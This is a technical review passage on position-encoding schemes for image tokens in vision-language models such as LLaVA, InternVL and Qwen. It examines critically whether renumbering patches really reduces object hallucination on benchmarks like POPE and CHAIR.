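Chen, Li and colleagues raise a different objection to CCA: it assumes the important content is in the middle. CCA replaces a preference for the lower right with one for the centre, as does MCA, whose highest indices are also in the middle. The size of this effect depends on which text token is attending. For the first question token, the aligned curve with base 10,000 gives 0.97 at the centre and 0.66 at the edge under CCA, compared with 0.97 and 0.25 at the two ends of raster order. By the first answer token after a 20-token question, the CCA values are 0.61 and 0.56, and by answer token 500 they are nearly equal. The preference for the centre should therefore affect how the model reads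 the question much more than how it writes a long description.

PyPE starts with CCA's rings and merges the two innermost index groups at regular intervals, every second layer in the preferred setting. In the deeper layers, all patches end up with the same index, which removes the preference for central patches but also any help the indices gave in telling patches apart.

### The offset the model learned

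In a model trained in raster order, the bottom-right patch always comes directly before the text. Xie and colleagues argue that CCA needs retraining because it breaks this arrangement. They say the last image token before the text under CCA is "an arbitrary border patch", but in Xing and colleagues' paper the indices increase from the edge to the centre, so the four central patches come last. The matrix that Xie and colleagues print for CCA also has its highest index in the middle.

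The corrected objection is still reasonable. CCA puts central patches at the distances the bottom-right corner had during training, while DAPE-BR keeps that corner nearest to the text. But Xie and colleagues trace the learned offset to language-only pretraining, from which Vicuna cannot have learned anything about the corner of an image. LLaVA's training on images is a more plausible source. DAPE-BR also changes learned offsets, because it moves the top-left patch from 576 steps before the first question token to 144.

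CCA can run without retraining. When Xie and colleagues applied it to the existing LLaVA weights, the model's average accuracy on POPE was almost the same as with retraining, but it did far worse on another benchmark, SQA. Renumbering therefore does not necessarily ruin a trained model, but it may harm performance on tasks that a test of object presence, such as POPE, does not cover.

### Comparing the attention maps

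Zhao and colleagues map the attention from question tokens to image patches under raster order, CCA and MCA, averaged over 3,000 questions from POPE's adversarial setting. They say that CCA redirects attention from the lower right to the centre, and that MCA makes better use of the whole picture. On the index grids, though, MCA differs from CCA mainly in the shape of the contours around the centre. MCA's indices also favour the middle of each edge over the corners, while CCA gives both the same index.

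Xie and colleagues made similar maps from the first decoder layer. The map for the retrained CCA model peaks in the middle. When they moved CCA's reference point to the bottom-right corner without retraining, the peak shifted towards that corner. Using the averaged distance instead spread attention more evenly, and the complete DAPE-BR gave the most uniform map. They interpret this uniformity as the strongest suppression of long-term decay.

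That interpretation does not fit the decay curve. DAPE-BR leaves the farthest patch 144 steps from the first question token, where the aligned score is 0.40, while CCA leaves it 12 steps away, where the score is 0.66. If distance determined the map, CCA's should be more even. Xie and colleagues also rescaled each map separately to run from 0 to 1, so a map with tiny differences between patches can look as uneven as one with large differences, and the colours do not show the image's total attention. Only the CCA map comes from a retrained model.

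First-layer attention maps may also reveal little about the rest of the decoder. Chen, Li and colleagues followed one picture through every layer of two LLaVA-1.5 models, one trained with raster order and the other with CCA. In the first layer, CCA directed attention to more relevant areas. From the third layer to the last, however, each model largely kept its own pattern. The researchers attribute this to a few anchor tokens, which collect attention and summarise what came before. Since the rotation applies in every layer, a pattern that stays fixed on a few tokens must depend heavily on their content. This is one example with one prompt, but it is a reason not to infer the behaviour of a 32-layer decoder from its first layer.

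### Scenes with thousands of patches

Distance should matter more when a model receives many images at once. LLaVA-3D, a model for three-dimensional scenes, takes 16 views of 576 patches each, or 9,216 image tokens. With a base of 10,000, the aligned curve reaches zero at a distance of about 5,600 steps, and the earliest views are farther than that from the text.

*C2RoPE* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each patch in this model three indices: its original place in the sequence, $m$, and two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, counted from the centre of its view. Of the 128 dimensions in a query or key, the 96 that rotate fastest use $m$, and the slowest 32 alternate between $x$ and $y$. Ye and colleagues chose the slowest dimensions for the coordinates to keep small spatial changes from disturbing the order that the language model had learned.

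The coordinates have almost no effect in the slow dimensions. The fastest of these turns by 0.001 radian per step, and opposite edges of a view are 22 steps apart on this scale, so the largest turn across a picture is about 0.02 radian. For aligned arrows, that lowers the cosine by less than 0.03%. It may matter more that these dimensions no longer use the patch's place in the sequence. Ye and colleagues write that text tokens need no extra processing, but they don't specify the coordinates of a text query. If a text query uses zero for both, the slow quarter gives the same score however long the answer becomes. If it uses its place in the sequence, the distance keeps growing in the slow quarter too.

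The mask groups patches by their Chebyshev distance from the centre, which produces the same square rings as CCA. C2RoPE follows LLaVA-3D's two-stage training, and Ye and colleagues apply the same mask to every view. They compare it with CCA and MCA on a subset of SQA3D, a set of questions about indoor scenes. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Numbering in LLaVA-3D | Test set | Validation set |
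|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 55.6 | 51.5 |
| MCA | 55.5 | 50.9 |
| CCA | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| C2RoPE | 56.8 | 51.6 |

Compared with raster order, CCA scored 0.6 points higher on one set and 0.6 lower on the other, and MCA scored slightly lower on both. With a looser rule for matching answers, the differences ranged from −0.1 to +0.8 points. These effects are small, given that raster order puts some patches more than 9,000 steps from the question. C2RoPE scored highest on both sets, although it keeps the full sequence index in three-quarters of its dimensions and so does much less to bring the image closer to the text.

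## Whether renumbering the grid reduces hallucination

Papers on all three numberings report large improvements on POPE. Xing and colleagues raise the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on MSCOCO photographs from 81.38% to 86.86% with the square rings of CCA. Zhao and colleagues report a rise from 79.8% to 86.5% with MCA, and Xie and colleagues report one from 81.46% to 88.25% with DAPE-BR, which needs no training. However, the baseline scores come from a model that picked its answers partly at random. Most of the improvement disappears when the unmodified model gives its most probable answer instead.

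### Where the low baseline came from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then chooses one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Direct sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Beam search follows several candidate answers at once and returns the one with the highest overall probability.

Xing and colleagues took their POPE baseline from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead of measuring it themselves. That baseline is the average of five runs with direct sampling. On yes-or-no questions, sampling mostly adds mistakes. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5 assigns a probability of 91.2% to the correct answer, "no", and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy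 decoding always gets this question right, while sampling gets it wrong about one time in eleven.

Yin and colleagues measured 87.1% accuracy for the unmodified model with greedy decoding on POPE's random setting with MSCOCO images. The borrowed baseline is 83.29%. CCA scores 88.03%, so its lead is 4.7 points over the borrowed baseline and 0.9 over the greedy result. On the adversarial setting with GQA images, greedy decoding gives 80.9% instead of 75.08%, which reduces CCA's lead from 7.1 points to 1.3. Each setting has 3,000 questions, so an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

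LLaVA-1.5's developers had already published higher scores than the borrowed ones. Liu and colleagues reported F1 rather than accuracy, and so did Xing and colleagues alongside their accuracies:

| F1 on MSCOCO images | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, direct sampling | 81.33 | 80.06 | 77.57 | 79.65 |
| Unmodified, developers' own test | 87.3 | 86.1 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
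| CCA | 86.65 | 85.54 | 84.42 | 85.54 |

On average, CCA is slightly below the model it is supposed to improve.

Zhao and colleagues label their baseline of 79.8% "greedy search", but this is probably a mistake. Leng, Zhang and colleagues' sampled results average 79.8% for accuracy and 79.3 for F1 across three image collections, and both numbers match Zhao and colleagues' greedy baseline to the first decimal. Zhao and colleagues' beam search row for MME also contains the four scores that Leng, Zhang and colleagues obtained by direct sampling.

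Zhao and colleagues' POPE results also include 86.0% for unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with beam search, only half a point below MCA. Beam search and greedy decoding should nearly always agree on a one-word answer, so a real greedy baseline would probably be close to 86% too. (The rows may average over different image collections, which makes the half point itself unreliable.)

### Testing every numbering the same way

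The best check comes from Chen, Li and colleagues, who compared raster order and CCA with their own PyPE and with a single index for all patches. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and TinyLLaVA, a three-billion-parameter model with a different encoder and decoder, using the same evaluation software throughout. They are also somewhat independent, whereas MCA-LLaVA shares two authors with CCA. The table gives POPE accuracy averaged over the three settings.

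| Model | Raster order | CCA | One index | PyPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA (3B) | 87.0 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.0 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 87.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.5 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.8 |

All twelve averages are within about one point of each other. CCA is half a point worse than raster order in both LLaVA models and 0.2 points better in TinyLLaVA. Chen, Li and colleagues had a reason to want good results for PyPE, but it gains only 0.1 points in the 7B model and loses 0.6 in the 13B model.

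The 7B model with CCA scores nearly the same in both papers, 86.9% in Xing and colleagues' test and 86.6% in this one. The unmodified model scores 81.4% in one paper and 87.0% in the other, which almost entirely explains why CCA shows a large gain in one and none in the other.

The raster model may not have been newly trained. Its MME perception and ScienceQA scores match the published scores of the original LLaVA-1.5, so Chen, Li and colleagues may have used the released weights. If so, small differences between it and the newly trained models could come from the training run rather than the numbering.

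MME shows the same pattern. Four of its parts, on the existence, number, position and colour of objects, serve as a hallucination test with a maximum of 800 points. Xing and colleagues report a rise from 565.33 to 641.66 with CCA, but the baseline again comes from direct sampling, where the total had a standard deviation of 33 points over five runs. Zhao and colleagues report 650.00 for MCA. In Chen, Li and colleagues' evaluation, the 7B model scores 651.66 unmodified and 646.66 with CCA. The 13B model improves with CCA, from 675.00 to 701.67, mainly because it counts better.

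### Missed objects and invented ones

POPE accuracy counts missed objects as well as invented ones, and only the invented ones are object hallucinations. Because half of the questions concern absent objects, the published scores are enough to calculate how many errors of each kind a model made. These are the results for the random setting with MSCOCO images:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Objects missed (of 1,500) | Objects invented (of 1,500) | Accuracy |
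|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, direct sampling | 408 | 93 | 83.3% |
| Unmodified, greedy | 355 | 32 | 87.1% |
| CCA | 335 | 24 | 88.0% |
| DAPE-BR | 243 | 55 | 90.1% |

Changing the decoding method removes 61 invented objects, and CCA removes another 8. Missed objects are more common than invented ones in every row, so a higher POPE score may reflect fewer misses rather than less hallucination.

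DAPE-BR has the highest accuracy. Compared with the unmodified greedy model, it wrongly reports 23 more objects but misses 112 fewer. A model that merely answered yes more often would change in the same way. Yin and colleagues showed that this alone can raise the score, because greedy LLaVA-1.5 answers yes to only 39.2% of these questions when the correct share is 50%. In one test they added an instruction to answer yes if possible, and in another they forced a yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. Both changes improved POPE scores about as much as published methods for reducing hallucination.

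Signal detection theory separates a model's tendency to answer yes from its ability to tell present objects from absent ones. It converts the rates of yes answers for present and absent objects into positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them, called d′. The unmodified greedy model answers yes for 76.3% of present objects and 2.1% of absent ones, which gives a d′ of 2.75. DAPE-BR's rates are 83.8% and 3.7%, and its d′ is 2.78. If the normal curve is a fair description, DAPE-BR is hardly any better at recognizing objects and mainly answers yes more often. CCA's d′ is 2.91, but with only 24 invented objects, that difference could easily be chance.

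The results on the harder settings fit this reading. Compared with the unmodified 7B model in Chen, Li and colleagues' evaluation, DAPE-BR is 1.7 points better on the random and popular settings but only 0.2 points better on the adversarial one. Extra yes answers lower the score more there, since the absent objects often appear in such scenes. This can't be checked against Xie and colleagues' own baselines, which use direct sampling and beam search rather than greedy decoding.

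CCA's most favourable POPE result is in the adversarial setting with GQA images. There it reports about 281 objects that are not in the image, compared with 347 for Yin and colleagues' greedy model, but it misses about 26 more objects that are. The difference could reflect a real reduction in hallucination, a general tendency to answer yes less often, or both.

### Captions give better evidence

The CHAIR results are more informative because Xing and colleagues compared the two models under the same decoding method. They had each model describe 500 MSCOCO images in detail, with a limit of 512 or 64 tokens. Recall is the share of objects in an image that the description mentions.

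| Limit and decoding | Numbering | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, greedy | Raster | 46.2 | 12.9 | 80.3 | 97.2 |
| 512, greedy | CCA | 43.0 | 11.5 | 80.4 | 96.6 |
| 512, beam | Raster | 49.4 | 13.9 | 79.9 | 96.1 |
| 512, beam | CCA | 48.6 | 13.4 | 79.9 | 94.2 |
| 64, greedy | Raster | 21.0 | 6.2 | 66.3 | 54.9 |
| 64, greedy | CCA | 18.2 | 5.4 | 66.7 | 54.5 |
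| 64, beam | Raster | 18.2 | 5.8 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| 64, beam | CCA | 16.0 | 5.3 | 64.8 | 52.7 |

CCA has lower hallucination scores in all four comparisons. Its captions are about as long as before and mention at least as many real objects, so the improvement does not come from saying less.

The gains are small, though. With greedy decoding and the 512-token limit, 16 fewer captions out of 500 contain an invented object. If the two sets of captions were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.1 points, nearly as large as the 3.2-point difference itself. Using the same images for both models should reduce the error somewhat. With beam search, the difference is only four captions. OPERA, a decoding method that discourages over-reliance on a few tokens, helped more than CCA in that setting, lowering CHAIR-S from 49.4 to 46.8. Combining the two methods lowered it to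 45.0.

MCA has a much larger effect. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-S falls from 47.0 to 38.0 and CHAIR-I from 13.8 to 10.9. Recall stays at 76.6, and average caption length falls only from 94.2 to 92.5, too little to explain the improvement. In the 13B model, CHAIR-S falls from 44.0 to 37.2. These are the strongest figures for renumbering, and the problem with the POPE baseline does not necessarily apply to them.

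The scores are less reliable for comparing MCA with CCA. Zhao and colleagues report the same CHAIR scores for CCA as CCA's own paper, but the unmodified model's recall is 76.6 in their paper and 80.3 in CCA's. The same model should not differ that much on the same test, so the two papers probably used different images or settings. MCA's 38.0 and CCA's 43.0 therefore do not show how much better one is than the other.

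The improvement also nearly disappears in InternVL-7B, the only non-LLaVA model on which Zhao and colleagues tried MCA. CHAIR-S falls from 45.8 to 44.9, a tenth of the drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although InternVL had almost as much room to improve and also uses RoPE. This suggests that most of the benefit depends on something particular to LLaVA or its training, though Zhao and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the method is robust.

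### The gain comes early in the caption

Xing and colleagues point out that long answers extend farther from the image and contain more hallucinations, and they say that CCA helps by shortening the distance. If CCA countered an effect that grows with answer length, it should help long captions much more than short ones. With greedy decoding, it lowers CHAIR-S by 3.2 points (7%) for long captions and 2.8 points (13%) for short ones, so the proportional reduction is larger for short captions.

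A closer look is possible because greedy decoding always produces the same text. A caption that stops at 64 tokens is just the beginning of the longer caption that the same model writes for the same picture. Assuming that Xing and colleagues used the same 500 images for both limits, subtracting one score from the other gives the share of captions whose first invented object comes after token 64:

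| Numbering | First invented object within 64 tokens | First invented object later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 21.0% | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| CCA | 18.2% | 24.8% | 43.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement therefore happens in the first 64 tokens. Among captions with no error up to that point, 31.9% go wrong later in raster order and 30.3% under CCA. (This subtraction doesn't work for beam search, which can change the opening of a caption depending on what follows.)

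The pattern fits the aligned curve, on which CCA's advantage shrinks as the answer grows. But better training on the image as a whole would also help early in the answer, so the timing does not prove that distance was the cause. The shrinking advantage counts against CCA as a remedy for attention that fades over a long answer.

### Short distances can make things worse

Zhao and colleagues tested two other numberings that also bring the image close to the text. One counts from both the corners and the centre and uses only 12 indices. The other, reverse MCA, counts outward from the centre and uses 23, the same number as MCA.

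| Numbering | Indices | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | 576 | 47.0 | 13.8 | 76.6 |
| Reverse raster order | 576 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 75.2 |
| Corners and centre | 12 | 52.4 | 14.2 | 81.9 |
| Reverse MCA | 23 | 50.8 | 14.4 | 74.9 |
| MCA | 23 | 38.0 | 10.9 | 76.6 |

(Zhao and colleagues print 526 indices for the two raster orders, presumably a typing error.)

Both alternatives have higher CHAIR-S scores than raster order, even though their patches are far closer to the text. For the 12-index version, part of the increase may come from fuller captions, since recall rises by more than five points and CHAIR-I barely changes. That explanation does not fit Reverse MCA, whose captions mention fewer real objects and more invented ones.

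Reverse MCA is an especially good control because it reverses MCA's order without changing the set of distances to the text or the number of patch pairs that can attend to each other. The distances stay the same because MCA's indices are spread symmetrically, with as many patches on the lowest index as on the highest, as many on the second lowest as on the second highest, and so on. The central patches come last in MCA and can attend to the whole picture, while in reverse MCA the corner patches do. CHAIR-S still differs by 12.8 points between the two.

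Rotary decay can't easily explain such a difference during captioning. After a 20-token question, the patches are between 21 and 43 steps from the first answer token in both versions. The aligned score with base 10,000 ranges only from 0.61 to 0.53 over that interval, and by answer token 500 the patches' scores barely differ. The causal mask is a more likely explanation. Photographers usually put the main subject near the middle, so it may help if central patches can gather information from the rest of the image before the text attends to them.

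Chance in training could also explain the result, since none of these papers reports repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues' scores of 44.9 and 48.1 also cannot be percentages of exactly 500 captions, so the number of images may have varied between tests. But unless the ablation is badly flawed, shortening the distance is not enough to reduce hallucination. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the same figures that their choice of coordinates is best, which is consistent with the figures but does not explain why it works.

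### What renumbering costs on science questions

When Xie and colleagues applied CCA to the existing LLaVA-1.5 weights, POPE accuracy was 86.50%, but accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 66.80% to 53.54%. DAPE-BR scored 68.32%. (Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a series of questions about tables, which is a different dataset with the same abbreviation. Their citation and baseline both belong to ScienceQA.)

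One possible reason is that questions about science diagrams depend more on layout than questions about whether an object is present. DAPE-BR preserves more of that layout than CCA and keeps the bottom-right corner next to the text. Xie and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately only on POPE, so it isn't clear which part protects the ScienceQA score.

Retraining repairs the damage but does not reliably improve on the original model. For the 7B model with CCA, published ScienceQA scores range from 67.3% (Zhao and colleagues) to 69.9% (Xie and colleagues), all above the original 66.8%. Chen, Li and colleagues found that CCA raised the 7B model's score from 66.80% to 68.72% but lowered the 13B model's from 71.15% to 70.00% and TinyLLaVA's from 71.24% to 70.45%.

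MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the image, has another baseline problem. Xing, Zhao and Xie and their colleagues all compare their methods with a published score of 30.0 for LLaVA-1.5. DAPE-BR reaches 34.92, but Chen, Li and colleagues measured 35.25 for the unmodified model.

In their tests, CCA helps most consistently on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people. Accuracy rises by 6.8 points in TinyLLaVA, 2.2 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 2.6 in the 13B model. Giving all patches one index helps at least as much in the two smaller models and only 0.01 points less in the 13B model, so the order of the rings probably doesn't explain these gains.

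### Little evidence from newer models

These hallucination results come from LLaVA-1.5, TinyLLaVA and an early version of InternVL. Ye and colleagues tried CCA and MCA on three-dimensional scenes, but their only evidence on hallucination is one example answer. None of the five papers tests the numberings on a Qwen model or a recent InternVL.

The results may not carry over to other models. Recent Qwen models use multi-axis RoPE, so numbering the grid in rings would replace a two-dimensional scheme instead of raster order. Decoders with a larger RoPE base also have less decay to correct. The gain on InternVL-7B was close to zero, so a large improvement in LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence that other models would improve as much.

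## Giving image tokens smaller or shared position steps

Long inputs are another reason to number image tokens differently. A single 576-token photograph fits easily within the range of position indices a decoder was trained on, but a hundred photographs or a long video can exceed it. Several methods keep the patches in their usual order but use fewer indices than the image has tokens. Recent Qwen models give each patch separate row and column indices, which also reduces the range of indices an image takes up, as a side effect.

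### Fractional steps

In most vision-language models the index rises by one with every token. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *V2PE*, use a smaller step $\delta$ for image tokens:

$$p_i = p_{i-1} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } i \text{ is text} \\ \delta & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to an image} \end{cases}$$

The step is one of nine values: 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. RoPE can handle fractions because the rotation angle is the index times a speed. All tokens of one image share the same step. The training software picks the step separately for each image, and the user can choose any of the nine at test time. With a step of 1/256, a 256-token image advances the index by one, as much as a single word.

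Ge and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL2-2B this way on a mixture of short tasks and inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In a second stage, they added inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. In the hardest test, the model must find a particular image in a long document of text and pictures. The table gives the scores on this test for the largest and smallest steps.

| Longest training input | Step at test time | 1K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
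|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 1 | 83.0 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 32K | 1/256 | 100.0 | 79.3 | 81.5 | 61.2 | 56.9 | 36.7 | 6.0 |
| 256K | 1 | 91.0 | 96.6 | 93.1 | 56.1 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| 256K | 1/256 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 64.5 |

The gains on very long inputs are large, but they probably have more to do with avoiding unfamiliar position indices than with reducing long-term decay. With a step of 1, the model trained on inputs of 256,000 tokens does well up to 64,000 tokens and then collapses. The nine steps average 0.22, so if each image drew its step at random in training, an input of 256,000 image tokens would typically have covered only about 57,000 indices, close to where the collapse begins. Text in the input would raise that figure somewhat. The rows with a step of 1 are therefore a weak baseline at greater lengths.

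Unfamiliar indices may not fully explain the decline on long inputs. Ge and colleagues also trained a model on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens with ordinary position steps, and its performance began to decline after about 8,000 tokens. When they compressed its indices at test time with linear interpolation, a standard method for extending language models, it scored 56.0 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 79.3 for V2PE with the smallest step.

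On a set of long question-answering tasks, the best step depends on the length of the input. At 16,000 tokens, a step of 1/4 is best, but it scores only 1.1 points higher than a step of 1 (63.4 against 62.3). At 64,000 tokens, a step of 1/16 is best and scores 16.6 points higher than a step of 1.

The step hardly matters on short inputs, which are more relevant to hallucination. The same trained weights score 88.4 on POPE with a step of 1, 88.7 with 1/2 and 88.0 with 1/256. The smallest step puts almost all of a 256-token image within one index of the question, about as close as any renumbering can, but the model gets no better at saying which objects are present. It may have learned to mostly ignore spacing that changed at random during training. Document reading gets slightly worse, with DocVQA falling from 84.9 to 81.6. Ge and colleagues suspect this is because InternVL2 had adapted to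 whole steps before they fine-tuned it. Another possible explanation is that reading a page depends on telling neighbouring patches apart by their indices.

In V2PE's ablations, pooling image tokens into fewer ones also saved position indices, but retrieval performance dropped sharply once an image had fewer than 16 tokens left. V2PE stayed stable because it keeps every token, so keeping the image patches matters more than keeping whole position steps between them. Using smaller steps for text instead of images improved performance on language tasks but harmed it on image tasks.

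Like the ring numberings, V2PE doesn't slow the growth of distance during an answer, because answer tokens are text and still take full steps.

### Sharing indices with a thumbnail

Many models encode a picture twice, once as a small thumbnail and once enlarged and cut into tiles. In LLaVA-NeXT, a square picture enlarged to twice its width and height gives 576 thumbnail tokens followed by 2,304 detailed ones. The first detailed token shows the top-left corner. The thumbnail token for that corner is 576 steps back, but the thumbnail token for the bottom-right corner is only one step back.

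*ID-Align* (Li and Zhang, 2025) gives each high-resolution token the position index of the thumbnail token that covers the same part of the image. The 2,880 tokens then share 576 indices, which keeps matching tokens close together and puts the farthest patch 576 steps from the question instead of 2,880.

The implementation may not preserve this correspondence exactly. It arranges the thumbnail's indices in a grid, enlarges the grid by interpolation and rounds the results. Rounding would be unnecessary if the interpolation copied the nearest index, so it presumably averages neighbours. If so, a position halfway between patch 0 and patch 24, which is directly below it, would get index 12, which belongs to a patch in the middle of the top row.

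Li and Zhang trained LLaVA-NeXT models with and without the change, using two different decoders and encoders, and tested all of them with greedy decoding. Their comparison therefore avoids the low baseline scores from sampling that inflated the gains from ring numbering.

| Decoder and encoder | Numbering | Average of 9 benchmarks | POPE accuracy | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, CLIP | Raster order | 64.57 | 87.97 | 66.58 |
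| Vicuna 7B, CLIP | ID-Align | 65.39 | 88.66 | 68.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SigLIP | Raster order | 71.72 | 89.17 | 78.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SigLIP | ID-Align | 72.03 | 89.16 | 78.48 |

The Vicuna model improves on all nine benchmarks, though by less than a point on average. Li and Zhang highlight a gain of 6.09 points on MMBench's relation questions, from 60.87% to 66.96%. This corresponds to seven more correct answers out of 115, from 70 to 77.

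With Qwen, the POPE score does not change. Li and Zhang attribute this to its RoPE base, which they put at 10 million, and say that a large base makes a model less sensitive to position indices. That fits the formula, but the aligned curve still predicts a benefit, though a smaller one. Moving a patch from 2,880 steps away to 576 raises its normalised score by 0.17 with a base of 10,000 and by 0.10 with a base of 10 million. The Qwen model also has a different encoder and higher starting scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base.

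They also tested for long-term decay directly by sampling query-key pairs before rotation from every layer of Vicuna-7B, then increasing the distance between each query and key while keeping their content fixed. The average score fell, but the pairs came from Wikipedia text, so the test doesn't establish whether the same happens between text queries and image keys.

### CoMemo's positions and its memory

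*CoMemo* applies nearly the same numbering to InternVL2, where one view of a picture takes 256 tokens and a thumbnail with six tiles takes 1,792. Each patch in a tile gets the index of the thumbnail patch at the same place, so the picture again spans 256 indices. The paper argues that the extra tiles worsen the neglect of the image by pushing it farther away. But the tiles also add 1,536 image tokens that can receive attention, so the image's total share could rise even if each patch gets less.

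CoMemo also feeds the image tokens into a second path, which the paper calls a memory. After every fourth decoder layer, an extra layer lets each text token attend to the image tokens alone, and a learned gate controls how much of the result the model adds to the text token's vector. This extra layer has its own softmax, so its weights on the image always sum to one, however long the answer gets. The layer still applies RoPE, but if distance lowers every patch's score by the same amount, the weights don't change.

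When CoMemo's first training stage ran too long, the model relied on the memory path at the expense of the ordinary one, because only the memory path and the projector were trained in that stage. CoMemo therefore freezes the gates partway through the stage.

The main comparison is between three models, each with two billion parameters and trained on the same data. One has the ordinary design, one receives the image only through cross-attention (attention from text to a separate set of image tokens), and the third is CoMemo.

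| Design | COCO captions | LLaVABench | MMDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the decoder's input | 79.1 | 62.9 | 28.7 |
| Cross-attention only | 84.9 | 50.8 | 31.5 |
| CoMemo | 98.6 | 66.9 | 38.7 |

The gains on LLaVABench and MMDU, which both require long answers, are consistent with a path that text cannot dilute. Scores fell on two tests of reading text and charts, from 75.6 to 73.6 on ChartQA and from 74.2 to 72.6 on TextVQA.

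These gains can't be credited to the numbering alone, because CoMemo changes both the positions and the memory of the ordinary design. ID-Align is a better guide to what the positions contribute. It makes almost the same change to the indices without adding a memory path, and gains 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. The models and benchmarks differ too much to subtract one paper's gains from the other's, but the memory more plausibly explains CoMemo's rise of nearly 20 points on captions.

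### Separate indices for time, height and width

Qwen2-VL introduced multi-axis RoPE, which Qwen calls M-RoPE. Every token has three indices instead of one. For a text token all three are equal, so text on its own behaves exactly as under ordinary RoPE. For an image that begins at index $s$, the patch in row $r$ and column $c$ (both counted from zero) gets

$$(t, h, w) = (s,\; s+r,\; s+c)$$

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* that the text after an image starts one step past the image's largest position index. In a 24-by-24 grid starting at index $s$, the largest index is $s+23$, so the text starts at $s+24$. The image spans 24 steps rather than 576, and neighbouring rows are one step apart, as they are in the picture.

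Multi-axis RoPE brings the image much closer at the start of an answer, but as with the rings of CCA, the shorter distance does not last through a long answer. After a 20-token question, the first answer token is 44 steps from the top-left patch on all three axes, and answer token 500 is 543 steps away. Because the three distances are equal, the ordinary aligned curve applies to this patch however the model divides its dimension pairs among the axes. With a base of one million, the normalised score falls from 0.68 to 0.50. This drop is about four times as large as in raster order, where the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.45.

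The division of pairs matters more for telling patches and video frames apart. Qwen2.5-VL gives the fastest 16 of its 64 pairs to time, the next 24 to height and the slowest 24 to width. These are the resulting turning speeds with a base of one million, in radians per step:

| Axis | Fastest pair | Slowest pair | Largest turn across 24 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 0.039 | 0 (all patches share one time index) |
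| Height | 0.032 | 0.00022 | 0.73 |
| Width | 0.00018 | 0.0000012 | 0.0041 |

Moving from the top of the picture to the bottom rotates some pairs by 42 degrees, but moving from the left edge to the right rotates no pair by more than a quarter of a degree, so the decoder can hardly use the width index to tell columns apart. The time index, by contrast, has only fast-rotating pairs, which lose their alignment within a few dozen steps. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes attention between distant video frames fall off too quickly.

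Their remedy is to assign the pairs to the axes in turn, the first to time, the second to height, the third to width, and the fourth to time again. Each axis then has both fast and slow pairs. With the same base, the fastest width pair turns by about 0.65 radians per step, more than 3,000 times as fast as before. *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) describes the same interleaving for models that locate buttons on a screen, and notes that text keeps its ordinary encoding. This is because a text token's three indices are equal, so it makes no difference which index each pair uses.

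Qwen3-VL adopted the interleaved version. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that studies had found the uneven division hurt performance on long video. It does not give fading attention to still images as a reason for the change.

Huang and colleagues made two further observations that are hard to reconcile with a simple decay account. In a model with multi-axis RoPE, attention concentrated on the top-left corner of each image or frame, which is the corner farthest in both height and width from the text that follows. They also propose restarting an image's row and column indices from zero wherever the image occurs in the input. Because text indices keep increasing, this puts an image late in a conversation much farther from the text on those two axes, yet they report that the change helped the model focus on visual information. Their explanation is that language models tend to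 attend to small indices.

### Mirroring the columns

If the width index in Qwen2.5-VL hardly rotates anything, reversing it should have almost no effect. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* They left the pixels unchanged but reversed the order of the width indices, so that the leftmost column got the rightmost column's index. They did this separately in the vision encoder and the decoder, and asked the model whether one object was to the left or right of another. The table covers questions that the model had answered correctly for both the original picture and a true mirror image of it.

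| Model | Answers changed by mirroring in the encoder | Answers changed by mirroring in the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.5% | 2.5% |

Applying the mirror in the decoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed one answer out of 327. Cui and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence, because the mirror changes no rotation angle by more than 0.0062 radians, even for an image 36 tokens wide. A change this small could not have had a noticeable effect even on a model that relied heavily on position.

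Nearly all answers also stayed the same in the other two models, which makes the finding more convincing. InternVL3-2B has a single index for each token and uses all its rotary pairs, so the same mirroring changes the angles by 0.32 radians on average. Qwen3-VL interleaves its pairs, which gives width some fast-rotating pairs. Moving the tokens to mirrored places in the sequence while each kept its own index also changed few answers, so these models don't get left and right from the causal order either. They get it from the vision encoder, which has already encoded each patch's location in its vector.

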